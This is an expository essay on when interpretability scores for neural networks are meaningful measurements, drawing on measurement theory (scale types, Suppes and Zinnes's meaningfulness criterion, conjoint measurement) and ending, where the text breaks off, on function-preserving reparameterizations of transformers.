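# When an interpretability score is a meaningful measurement

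## Neural networks and the scores used to interpret them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, which a training procedure sets through many small automatic corrections. People design the procedure but not what the network learns from it, and reading the finished weights tells them very little. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a trained network has learned and how it gets from input to output. Within this field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internal computations, from behavioural work, which looks only at inputs and outputs.

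Much interpretability research reports its findings as numbers, such as the percentage of performance preserved, the number of active components, or the accuracy of a classifier. Researchers use these numbers to argue that one method beats another, or that one layer holds more of some kind of knowledge than the next. Some of these claims describe the network, but others depend on a choice the researcher could just as reasonably have made differently, such as the baseline used to calculate a percentage. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the networks and scores work.

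### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at one word can pick up something about an earlier word. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately, using simple units called neurons. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so after $\ell$ layers the vector at a position is

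$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the updates from the attention and MLP parts of layer $k$. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, as expositions usually do.) This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers read from it and add to it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into scores for the possible next tokens, and a standard formula turns those into probabilities.

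An activation is the vector the network computes at one site for one input position. The site might be the residual stream after layer 12 or the output of a single MLP. A thousand-token text therefore yields a thousand activations at each site, and nearly everything below uses these activations.

The usual measure of how well a language model predicts text is its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over all positions, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of France is", and Paris does follow, the loss at that position is about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the model gives the next correct token a probability of only 0.125, the loss there is 2.08 nats, and the average over the two positions is 1.39 nats. A model that gave every correct token a probability of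 0.25 would have the same average loss. Lower is better, and a loss of zero would mean the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

### Four tools for looking inside

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so studying an activation one neuron at a time works badly. One proposed explanation is superposition, the idea that networks may represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of this topic.

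A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull those directions apart. It is a small separate model, which researchers train on activations collected from the network, and it works in three steps. It first encodes: it multiplies the activation $x$ by a learned matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number for each of its units, called latents. There are usually several times more latents than $x$ has entries. Next it throws most of these numbers away. The simplest design sets every negative value to zero, an operation known as ReLU; another, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest. Then it decodes. Each latent has a fixed direction in the space of activations, and the SAE adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's value. In symbols, for the simplest design,

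$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

where $z$ holds the latents and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and, at the same time, penalises the total size of the latents so that few of them stay active.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with about 65,000 latents on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. If 100 latents are active at some position, that is roughly one in 650. A given latent might be active mainly on tokens that begin with the letter S. Researchers say "latent" rather than "feature" because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the method has yet to establish whether a latent corresponds to a feature of the network.

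A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations, without altering the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a linear classifier, using preprocessed activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, could tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

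A probe can show that a network's activations contain information, but not that the network uses it. Testing that requires changing the activations. An ablation replaces all or part of an activation with a reference value to remove the information it carried. The reference can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from another input. Gurnee and colleagues, in work that Shi and colleagues review, ablated a single neuron that responded to French text in a model with 70 million parameters, and the loss rose by 8%.

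The last tool is the circuit, a part of the network (some components and the connections between them) that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a particular behaviour. In the standard example, Elhage and colleagues found how a two-layer model whose layers contain only attention continues a repeated sequence, predicting C after the tokens A B C A B. Attention consists of several units, called heads, that work in parallel. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses that information to find the position of C and copies C as the prediction. The circuit is these two heads and the link between them.

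### The main families of scores

Each score takes its name from an attribute, the property it is supposed to measure. Six families cover most of what papers report.

| Family | Question the score is meant to answer | Typical number |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How much of the network's behaviour remains when a reconstruction replaces the activation? | Loss recovered, in percent |
| Sparsity | How few latents does an SAE need at one position? | L0, the average number of active latents |
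| Probing | Can a simple classifier find this property at this site? | Accuracy or error |
| Circuit faithfulness | Does this part of the network reproduce the behaviour of the whole? | Share of task performance kept |
| Representation similarity | Do two layers, or two networks, represent the same inputs alike? | An index, often from 0 to 1 |
| Automated interpretability | Can a description in words predict when a latent is active? | Accuracy or correlation |

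To test reconstruction, researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the network, run the remaining layers as normal, and measure how much the loss rises. Loss recovered expresses the result on a scale where 0% means the loss is as high as when the activation is ablated, and 100% means it is as low as when the activation is left unchanged. This score should be reported with a sparsity score, because an SAE free to use all its latents at once could reconstruct activations very well without explaining anything. A sparsity score isn't enough on its own either. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct perfectly with one latent active at a time and still offer no insight. Papers therefore plot the two scores against each other.

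Circuit faithfulness measures how well a network still does a task when the experimenter keeps the circuit and ablates everything else, the reverse of the usual ablation. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour, so a substantial part of the behaviour usually depends on the rest of the network.

Similarity scores exist because neurons in the same position may have entirely different roles in two networks that share a design but were trained separately. Comparing the fifth neuron of one with the fifth neuron of the other is then pointless. Canonical correlation analysis, one of the older methods, instead looks for combinations of neurons in one network whose activity rises and falls with that of combinations in the other on the same inputs.

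In automated interpretability, language models do the judging. One model receives texts on which a latent is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model uses that description to predict the latent's activity on new texts, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes. More accurate predictions earn a higher score.

### What people decide with them

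The most direct use of these scores is choosing how to build SAEs. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argued for a new design largely on the basis of loss recovered and L0. In typical settings, it needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. They also asked human raters to judge the latents in a small blind study but could not determine which design was more interpretable, so the study did not establish whether the better scores reflected better interpretability.

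Using a different score can also change which design ranks best. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs across more than 200 SAEs. The Matryoshka design, in which successively larger portions of the dictionary must each rebuild the activation on their own, ranked in the middle on reconstruction for a given sparsity but was the best on five of their eight metrics over the usual range of L0. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, notes that the field advances through small comparisons based on such scores, and that later work builds on whichever variant won.

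Researchers also use scores to rank layers, but the ranking can depend on how they read each layer. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the error of their probes fell with depth almost without interruption, from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, ran probes on 25 language models and 13 datasets and found no such pattern. The best layer was an early one in 61% of runs when they averaged the vectors over all positions, and a late one in 67% when they read a single summary position.

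Other claims concern what happens as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues repeated their ablation of a French-text neuron in a model of 6.9 billion parameters, and the loss rose by 0.2%, compared with 8% in the small one. These percentages are relative to different models' losses, however. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) concludes from probes that one signal about the letters in words grows with scale. Its preliminary runs probed every fourth layer and took the best result, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score. The final version probes twelve layers in every model and uses separate data to pick the layer, and the accuracies changed little.

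### Why nobody can just check

The "true features" of a language model are unknown, as Chanin says, so researchers cannot check an SAE's latents against them the way a thermometer maker can check a thermometer against the known temperature of melting ice. The scores above are proxies for comparing the latents with the true features.

Artificial data and networks trained on games can partly substitute for a language model whose features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) supplies artificial activations built from known directions, so researchers can count how many an SAE finds. However, its makers chose the structure of that data, and a language model's activations may be structured differently. A network trained on chess moves is a real trained network, and the position on the board is known exactly. Shi and colleagues report that on one such network, the best SAEs scored 0.48 for how well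 single latents picked out facts about the board, while linear probes scored 0.98. Most of the information was evidently in the activations, but the SAEs failed to isolate much of it. Chess covers only a small part of what a language model deals with, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists a wider suite of networks with known explanations as something the field still needs.

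### Three questions to ask of a score

Without an answer key, a score has to earn trust in other ways, and it helps to keep three questions apart.

One test of a statement about a score is whether it stays true, or stays false, under every permitted change of description. Dividing a loss in nats by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits, so the 1.39 nats of the earlier example become 2 bits. "Model A has half the loss of model B" is true in both units or in neither. "Model A's loss is lower by more than one" can be true in bits and false in nats, so it has no definite meaning without a unit. In measurement theory, a change of numbers that represents the same facts equally well is called an admissible transformation. Networks also allow less familiar changes of description. Doubling the weights and bias feeding a ReLU neuron and halving the weights leading out of it doubles the neuron's value but leaves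 every output of the network the same. A claim that this neuron is "more active" than its neighbour therefore should not rest on the size of that value.

A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result. Van der Ben and colleagues reran automated interpretability with a new random draw of example texts. On three of their four metrics, the ten top-scoring latents from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as expected by chance, or less, although the average scores had looked stable.

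A score is valid if it tracks the attribute it is meant to measure, and repeating the measurement cannot show whether it does. A latent's index in the dictionary is the same every time but measures nothing of interest. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which applies ideas from psychological testing to AI systems, gives the example of a sycophancy test that actually measures politeness. Such a test could return the same result every time, in any unit, and still be wrong about which model flatters its users.

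## When a statement about a measurement is meaningful

Everyone agrees that converting a loss from nats to bits leaves the loss itself unchanged. It is much less obvious which changes to the numbers are harmless for a score that is supposed to measure how interpretable a latent is. Psychologists had already faced the same difficulty, and the representational theory of measurement came out of their attempts to deal with it.

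In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physical scientists and psychologists to consider whether anyone could measure a sensation, such as the loudness of a tone. Its 19 members argued for seven years and did not agree. Some of them thought measurement required a physical operation that works like addition, such as laying two rods end to end, which nobody can do with sensations of loudness. The committee's main example was a loudness scale by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how freely one can change the numbers while they still serve their purpose. Later work gave this idea a mathematical basis, above all *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky published in 1971.

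### From comparisons to numbers

The theory begins with things people can observe before they have any numbers. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, illustrates it with a set of rigid rods. Without a ruler, one can still lay two rods side by side and see which is longer. One can also join two rods end to end and compare the result with a third. Write $a \succsim b$ for "a is at least as long as b" and $a \circ b$ for the two rods joined. Measuring length then means finding a function $f$ that gives every rod a positive number such that

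$$f(a) \ge f(b) \text{ exactly when } a \succsim b, \qquad f(a \circ b) = f(a) + f(b).$$

Such a function is a homomorphism, meaning that it carries the relations among the rods over into relations among numbers.

Whether a suitable $f$ exists depends on how the rods behave. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, list conditions that go back to the mathematician Otto Hölder in 1901. Any two rods must be comparable, and the comparisons must be transitive, so if a is at least as long as b, and b is at least as long as c, then a is at least as long as c. Joining longer rods must give longer results, and the way three rods are grouped when joined must not affect the resulting length. A joined rod must be longer than either of its parts, and enough copies of a short rod joined together must be longer than any given rod. There must also be enough short rods to fill the gaps in length between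 other rods. A proof that conditions like these guarantee a suitable $f$ is called a representation theorem. The conditions are claims about rods and could be false, so Krantz and colleagues, in a preface that Hand quotes, present such axiom systems mainly as empirical theories.

A second theorem, the uniqueness theorem, establishes how much choice remains once a suitable $f$ exists. Pick one rod $u$ as the unit. Lay $m$ copies of rod $a$ end to end, and suppose they reach at least as far as $n$ copies of $u$ but not as far as $n+1$ copies. Any $f$ that meets both requirements must then satisfy

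$$\frac{n}{m} \le \frac{f(a)}{f(u)} < \frac{n+1}{m}.$$

The two bounds differ by only $1/m$, so observation can determine the ratio $f(a)/f(u)$ to any precision by using more copies. Only $f(u)$, the number assigned to the unit, is left to choose. Choosing a different number multiplies every length by the same constant, as converting metres to feet does, and no other change is admissible.

If we can compare things but cannot join them, only the first requirement on $f$ remains. Vessonen explains in *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement* that, for a finite set, a suitable $f$ exists if every pair is comparable and the comparisons are transitive. If Maya prefers lemon cake to strawberry and strawberry to chocolate, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 7 and 6. Any strictly increasing function of a suitable $f$ is also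 suitable, which leaves far more freedom than a choice of unit.

We also choose the numerical operation. If $f$ turns joining into addition, then $e^f$ turns it into multiplication without losing information. Narens and Luce give the example of velocity. Velocities in the same direction add in classical physics, but in relativity $u$ and $v$ combine to $(u+v)/(1+uv/c^2)$, where $c$ is the speed of light. Physicists could rescale relativistic velocities so that they add as well, but they don't, because velocity would then no longer be distance divided by time. A claim about which transformations are admissible therefore depends on an agreement about which arithmetic operation represents which observation.

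### Scale types and the statements they allow

The class of admissible transformations defines a scale type. Stevens named the nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio types, and later authors added the absolute type for cases such as counting, where there is no unit or zero point to choose.

| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example | A meaningful statement | A statement that can change its truth |
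|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts | "These two have the same number" | "This one is higher" |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | "a is harder than b" | "a and b differ more than c and d" |
| Interval | $x \to \alpha x + \beta$, with $\alpha > 0$ | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | "The first rise was twice the second" | "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" |
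| Ratio | $x \to \alpha x$, with $\alpha > 0$ | Length, mass | "a is twice as long as b" | "a is longer than b by more than 1" |
| Absolute | None except leaving $x$ alone | The number of people in a room | "There are seven more here than there" | None |

The criterion of meaningfulness comes from *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963). A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the measurements in it. Suppes and Zinnes illustrate this with temperature. If the maximum was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and is 110 today, today's is 1.10 times yesterday's. In Celsius, the same temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. If the temperatures on three days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second. This ratio is the same in Celsius, because the shift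 of zero drops out of each difference and the change of unit cancels in the ratio.

"Meaningful" is a technical term here, and many meaningful statements are false. A statement that fails the test can still make sense. For example, "Today is 1.10 times as hot as yesterday, in Fahrenheit" is definitely true or false, but it is partly a statement about the Fahrenheit scale.

Stevens listed the permissible statistics for each scale type, and textbooks have often turned his list into rules about arithmetic. Suppes and Zinnes show why such rules can mislead. On an interval scale, "The maximum temperatures of Monday and Tuesday add up to more than Wednesday's" is not meaningful. "The average maximum was higher in January than in February" is meaningful, even though averaging also involves adding temperatures. Moving the zero point adds the same constant to both averages, so their order stays the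 same. But it adds twice as much to the sum of two days as to the single day, which can change which is larger. One therefore has to test the whole statement, because the same operation can be acceptable in one statement but not in another.

They also describe a difference scale, on which one may add a constant but not change the unit. The final scores that a language model gives to the possible next tokens are an example, if their job is to represent the model's probabilities. The model converts a score $s_i$ into a probability by

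$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

and adding $c$ to every score multiplies the top and the bottom by $e^c$, so every probability stays the same. "The score for 'Paris' is 2 higher than the score for 'Rome'" is meaningful, and implies that the model considers Paris about 7.4 times as likely. "The score for 'Paris' is twice the score for 'Rome'" is not.

### An average that changes sides

Suppose raters score the interpretability of two latents from each of two SAEs, X and Y. X's latents get 1 and 5, and Y's get 2 and 3.5, so X has the higher mean, 3 against 2.75. Taking the natural logarithm of every score changes X's scores to 0 and 1.61 and Y's to 0.69 and 1.25. Y then has the higher mean, 0.97 against 0.80.

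Taking logarithms did not change the order of any two latents. If the raters' judgements establish only an order, both sets of numbers represent those judgements equally well, and the statement "X is more interpretable on average" is meaningless. If equal steps on the rating scale correspond to equal steps in interpretability, the scale is an interval scale, the logarithm is not admissible, and the statement is true. The four scores can't show which case holds.

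Some comparisons of averages are meaningful even on an ordinal scale. Suppose X and Y have the same number of scores, each set sorted from lowest to highest. If X's score is at least as high as Y's in every position and higher in at least one, X has the higher mean after any strictly increasing rescaling, because the rescaling preserves each of those comparisons. This would have been true if X had scored 2.5 and 5. In the original example, X has both the worst latent and the best one, so stretching the bottom of the scale enough gives Y the higher mean, and stretching the top enough gives it to X.

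The median is usually recommended for ordinal data. It works when the number of scores is odd, because the median is then one of the scores and keeps its place in the order. When the number is even, people normally take the midpoint between the two middle scores, which brings the problem back. (With two scores per SAE, this median is the mean.) Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, recommend medians for ranking grant applications. X and Y show that geometric means depend on the choice of ordinal scale, although the same paper claims that they don't. The geometric means are 2.24 for X and 2.65 for Y, so Y ranks higher. If we replace each score $x$ by $e^x$, which preserves the order, they become $e^{3} \approx 20.1$ and $e^{2.75} \approx 15.6$, so X ranks higher.

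Stevens was less strict than his reputation suggests. He thought that, strictly speaking, nobody should compute means on ordinal scales, but he noted that doing so often led to fruitful results and that banning it would probably serve no good purpose. The size of the error depends on how unequal the scale's steps are. A researcher who doesn't know this can at least try a few plausible rescalings and see whether the ranking changes.

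### The same number as a record and as a measure

Most interpretability scores start out as counts or proportions, but that doesn't necessarily put them on the strongest type of scale. If a model correctly predicts a latent's activity on 83 texts out of 100, 83 is an absolute number as a count of correct predictions.

Suppes and Zinnes discuss the same temptation in mental tests. A kitchen scale gives readings of mass because somebody has shown that the position of its pointer corresponds to mass. Many psychological tests produce scores that nobody has shown to correspond to anything. A defender can always describe the score as a count of correct answers. That is logically sound and gives an absolute scale, but then the only justification for using the test is that it predicts something people care about, such as success at college. Evenly spaced marks on the dial don't help either, because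 if mass could only be ordered, readings of it would be ordinal however carefully the maker had spaced the marks.

So the same number can have two scale types, depending on what one uses it to describe. Pedersen and colleagues give an example about memory. Two groups of people study a list of words, one group more thoroughly than the other, and try to recall it after a short or a long interval. After the long interval, recall is 0.16 lower in the group that studied more and 0.30 lower in the group that studied less. A recall rate is an absolute number, so it is correct to say that recall fell more in the second group. But it would be wrong to conclude that memory strength also fell more, because Pedersen and colleagues constructed the example so that both groups lose exactly 10 units of strength. The difference in recall comes entirely from the curve that relates strength to recall, so repeating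 the experiment would produce the same difference and lead to the same mistaken conclusion about memory.

The same problem arises in automated interpretability. Suppose a change to one SAE raises the accuracy of predictions about its latents from 0.60 to 0.70, and a change to another SAE raises it from 0.90 to 0.95. The first gain in accuracy is twice as large as the second. But statisticians often prefer log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, partly because moving from 90% to 95% halves the errors. On that scale the first gain is 0.44 and the second is 0.75. Both scales put the four results in the same order, so if accuracy indicates only the order of interpretability, the statement "the first change improved interpretability more" has no definite truth value.

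Language modelling has a common case like this. Some papers report loss and others report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss in nats. A drop in loss from 3.0 to 2.5 is smaller than a drop from 2.0 to 1.2, but in perplexity the first drop is larger, 7.9 against 4.1. Both comparisons are correct, so anyone who wants to conclude that one model "got better at predicting text" by more than the other needs a reason to prefer one of the two quantities.

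A score may also predict things well without measuring any attribute. Pedersen and colleagues imagine a survey with a single question: how many Beach Boys records have you bought? The answers would correlate with age, and would therefore predict arthritis and heart disease, but nobody would conclude that the survey measures an attribute of Beach Boys health. Close agreement between two scores also does little on its own to prove that they measure the same attribute. A ruler measures the height of a stack of identical blocks, not its mass, even though the two are exactly proportional.

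### What evidence would establish more than an order

The committee of 1932 had a point, because lengths get their ratio scale from joining rods, and there is no obvious way to join two degrees of loudness or of interpretability. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to construct scales without joining. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, needs only an ordering of combinations of two factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of a gas whose volume depends on its temperature and pressure. One can construct scales for temperature and pressure from comparisons of volumes alone.

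Let $a, b, c$ be levels of one factor and $p, q, r$ levels of the other. The aim is to find two functions $\phi$ and $\psi$ such that

$$(a,p) \succsim (b,q) \text{ exactly when } \phi(a) + \psi(p) \ge \phi(b) + \psi(q).$$

Narens and Luce list the conditions that suffice. The order must be transitive and cover all combinations. It must satisfy independence: if $a$ beats $b$ when both are combined with $p$, it must also beat $b$ when both are combined with $q$. It must be possible to match any combination by adjusting one factor, and no difference may be infinitely large compared with another. The remaining condition, which carries the name of the mathematician Thomsen, is the least obvious. Write $\sim$ for a tie. If $(a,r) \sim (c,q)$ and $(c,p) \sim (b,r)$, then $(a,p) \sim (b,q)$ must hold as well. The reason is clearer in numbers. An additive representation would turn the two ties into

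$$\phi(a) + \psi(r) = \phi(c) + \psi(q), \qquad \phi(c) + \psi(p) = \phi(b) + \psi(r).$$

Adding the equations and cancelling $\phi(c)$ and $\psi(r)$ gives $\phi(a) + \psi(p) = \phi(b) + \psi(q)$. The third tie is therefore a prediction that an experiment can refute.

If the conditions hold, we can use ties to build equal steps. We fix a small step on the second factor, from $p_0$ to $p_1$. Starting at $a_0$, we find the level $a_1$ for which $(a_1, p_0) \sim (a_0, p_1)$, then the level $a_2$ for which $(a_2, p_0) \sim (a_1, p_1)$, and so on. Each step along the first factor compensates for the same step on the second, so all of these steps are equal. We can still choose the zero points and the unit, so both scales are interval scales.

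An experiment on interpretability could have the same form. The first factor could be the latent, and the second could be the number of example texts a reader sees before predicting the latent's activity on new texts. The experimenter would use only the order of the results, so would not have to decide whether accuracy or log-odds is the right scale. Independence would require that if one latent is easier to predict than another after 5 examples, it is also easier after 50. If the order of the two latents reversed, no rescaling could make the factors additive.

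A difference only in the size of an effect is weaker evidence against additivity, because rescaling may remove it, as in the memory example. When researchers compare two conditions of each of two factors, they usually report three effects, one for each factor and one for their interaction (how much the effect of one factor depends on the other). Pedersen and colleagues point out that some increasing transformation can always make the smallest of the three vanish, so an experimenter who wants to make a claim about an interaction should design the study to keep the interaction from being the smallest effect.

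The factors can combine in ways other than addition. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, discusses a model in which rats' problem-solving performance depends on food deprivation $d$, food reward $k$ and prior learning $h$ through the rule $[\phi(d) + \psi(k)]\,\chi(h)$. This rule has its own testable conditions.

These conditions are hard to test with noisy data. Taken literally, they require exact orders and exact ties, so a single stray observation would refute them. Pedersen and colleagues report that statisticians have only recently solved most of the problems of building error into such tests. Van der Ben and colleagues found in their reruns that interpretability scores can also be very noisy, so it would make sense to establish a stable order first. A successful conjoint experiment would show that the ease of predicting a latent from examples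 is a quantity, but people could still disagree about whether that is what they meant by interpretability.

### Objections

The most famous objection is a humorous story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, "On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers" (1953). A professor sells shirt numbers to football players from a machine, and the first-year students complain that theirs are too low. A statistician averages the numbers, despite protests that they are only labels, and finds that the machine is very unlikely to have given out such low ones by chance. The statistician argues that the calculation doesn't depend on where the numbers came from. The statistician is right, and the result is consistent with the representational theory. The complaint was about which numbers the machine gave out, and as a record of that, the numbers are on an absolute scale. Their origin would have mattered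 if the statistician had concluded that the first-years were worse at football.

In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) object to statistical software that used Stevens's types to guide an analysis. In their example, guests at a reception received raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival. One guest compared the winning number, 126, with her ticket to see whether she had won, and then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. She correctly used the number first as a label and then as a count. The example is a good argument against software that asks for the scale type of a column of data. It is a much weaker argument against Suppes and Zinnes, who also insist that nobody can determine a scale type from the numbers alone.

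The operational view goes further, holding that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations for measuring it. The physicist Percy Bridgman put this most strongly in 1927. On his view, length measured by ruler and length measured by light pulse are strictly two concepts. Applied to interpretability, this would make loss recovered with a zero ablation and loss recovered with a mean ablation two different attributes, and asking which better measures faithfulness would be pointless. Few philosophers now accept the view in this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it creates too many concepts and makes every procedure automatically reliable.

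Hand defends a milder version. He says that representational measurement aims at understanding how something works, while operational measurement aims at prediction, which can succeed without understanding, just as someone can drive well without knowing anything about engines. The two mostly apply in different fields, so they conflict less in practice than in theory. On this view, a score can have a legitimate use even if nobody can tie it to an attribute. If high scores on some SAE benchmark reliably predicted success at finding a model's errors, engineers would be right to use the benchmark. But they would have to demonstrate that it predicts this success, and they could not then claim to have discovered how interpretable the SAE is. Hand adds that a precise proxy can distort the objective once people use it for control, and gives school league tables as an example.

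The psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that his field is too lenient about what counts as measurement. According to Michell, measurement is the discovery of ratios that exist whether or not anyone measures them, so whether an attribute has the structure those ratios require is an empirical question. He argues that psychologists assume the answer and go straight to building tests. The textbook chapter *Measurement Theory* lists Michell among several critics who doubt that standard psychometric practice can show that mental attributes are quantitative, and notes that taking these critics seriously would require major changes in psychology. Michell's criticism applies at least as well to interpretability research. Researchers who report an average interpretability score to two decimal places assume that the steps on the scale are equal, usually without testing that assumption.

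Vessonen thinks that the mathematical theory and the psychologists' statistics need each other. The theory supplies conditional statements: if the comparisons satisfy these conditions, then a scale of this type exists. It can't show that the "if" part holds for real people or real test items, and that is where psychometrics comes in, with its methods for handling noisy responses. Vessonen's worked case is the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between a person's ability $\theta$ and an item's difficulty $b$:

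$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{\theta - b}}{1 + e^{\theta - b}}.$$

Here, person and item are the two factors of a conjoint structure, and the probability of a correct answer orders their combinations. If the model fits real responses well, that is some evidence that the conditions hold. This evidence is weaker than a direct test of each condition, because a model can fit tolerably well when a condition fails in a few places, but researchers can actually collect it.

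Suppes and Zinnes allow that constancy under admissible transformations may be necessary for a statement to be meaningful, but not sufficient. Narens and Luce write that it is by no means clear when this criterion is an adequate test. It works best for identifying claims that need either a reason for their particular scale or more modest wording.

### Earlier disputes over metrics in computing

Software engineers had this argument in the 1990s, over scores for the complexity of programs. Horst Zuse and others used measurement theory to derive strict rules. One was that complexity scores should be additive, so that the score of a program made of two blocks is the sum of the blocks' scores. Another was that researchers should not use common statistical methods, such as those based on means, unless they could prove that their scores were on an interval scale. Briand, El Emam and Morasca (1995)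 replied in *On the Application of Measurement Theory in Software Engineering* that many of these rules were premature, or would seriously hold back a young field if applied strictly.

Their case against additivity is convincing. Size is additive, but complexity depends on the relationships between the parts of a program, and putting two blocks together creates new relationships, so the complexity of the whole need not equal the sum. A ratio scale doesn't require addition either, since Suppes and Zinnes had already described procedures that produce one without it. Zuse's requirement was therefore a substantive theory of complexity, although he presented it as a rule of measurement.

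Briand and colleagues argue that common statistical methods tolerate moderately unequal steps, and that rank-based alternatives are more likely to miss real effects. This is reasonable for a field still looking for patterns, but it depends on the distortion being mild. In the example of X and Y, an ordinary logarithm was enough to reverse the result. Briand and colleagues still valued the theory as a way of making people state what they mean by a word like "complexity" before they attach a number to it.

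A more recent dispute is about search engines. A common score, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and third place 0.33. The score falls as much when that result moves from first place to second as when it moves from second place to not being found at all. Suppose that on two queries system A puts the first relevant result in places 1 and 4, and system B puts it in second place both times. A has the better average reciprocal rank, 0.625 against 0.5, but B has the better average position, 2 against 2.5.

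Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr argued in 2021, in "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation", that most such scores are not interval scales, so averages of them are suspect. They proposed replacing each score with its rank among the possible scores, which makes the steps equal. Alistair Moffat objected in 2022, in "Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval", that even spacing is just another choice. Moffat takes a search score to represent how useful a list of results is to the searcher, and considers any spacing legitimate if there is an outside reason for it. If people lose half the benefit when the right page comes second, then 1 and 0.5 are the right numbers, and even spacing would be worse. This is a good reply wherever someone can give such a reason, but the evidence for it must come from studies of people using search engines. Tetsuya Sakai had already objected in 2020, in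 "On Fuhr's Guideline for IR Evaluation", to an earlier list of prohibitions by Fuhr. Sakai worried that conferences and journals would treat contested rules as settled and impose them on authors and reviewers.

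## Which changes to a network a score should ignore

Converting a loss from nats to bits changes a number after someone has measured it. With a neural network, one can also rewrite the weights before measuring anything, sometimes in a way that leaves every output exactly the same. Such a rewriting is a function-preserving reparameterization. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron while halving the weights out of it is a small example. These rewritings are the basis of an argument against many scores:

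1. Some changes to a network's weights leave its output the same for every input.
2. Two networks that compute the same function cannot differ in any property of that function.
3. Therefore, a score that differs between two such networks does not measure a property of the function. It describes the parameterization, meaning the particular weights that express the function.

This is the criterion of Suppes and Zinnes, applied to weights instead of scales.

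### Three ways to rewrite a transformer

An MLP adds up the contributions of its neurons, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. We can therefore swap two neurons, each with its incoming and outgoing weights, without affecting anything later in the network. Such a swap can change whether neuron 17 responds to French text, but not whether some neuron in the layer does.

Rotating the whole residual stream is less obvious. Many current models normalise the stream with a step called RMSNorm before each layer reads it. Apart from a tiny constant in the denominator, the step is

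$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and the $\gamma_i$ are learned gains. The denominator depends only on the length of $h$, which a rotation preserves. If every gain is 1, we can rotate everything that the layers write into the stream and apply the reverse rotation wherever they read from it, and the outputs stay the same. A rotation can turn the activation (3, 4) into (5, 0), so "this activation lies along a single coordinate" can change from false to true.

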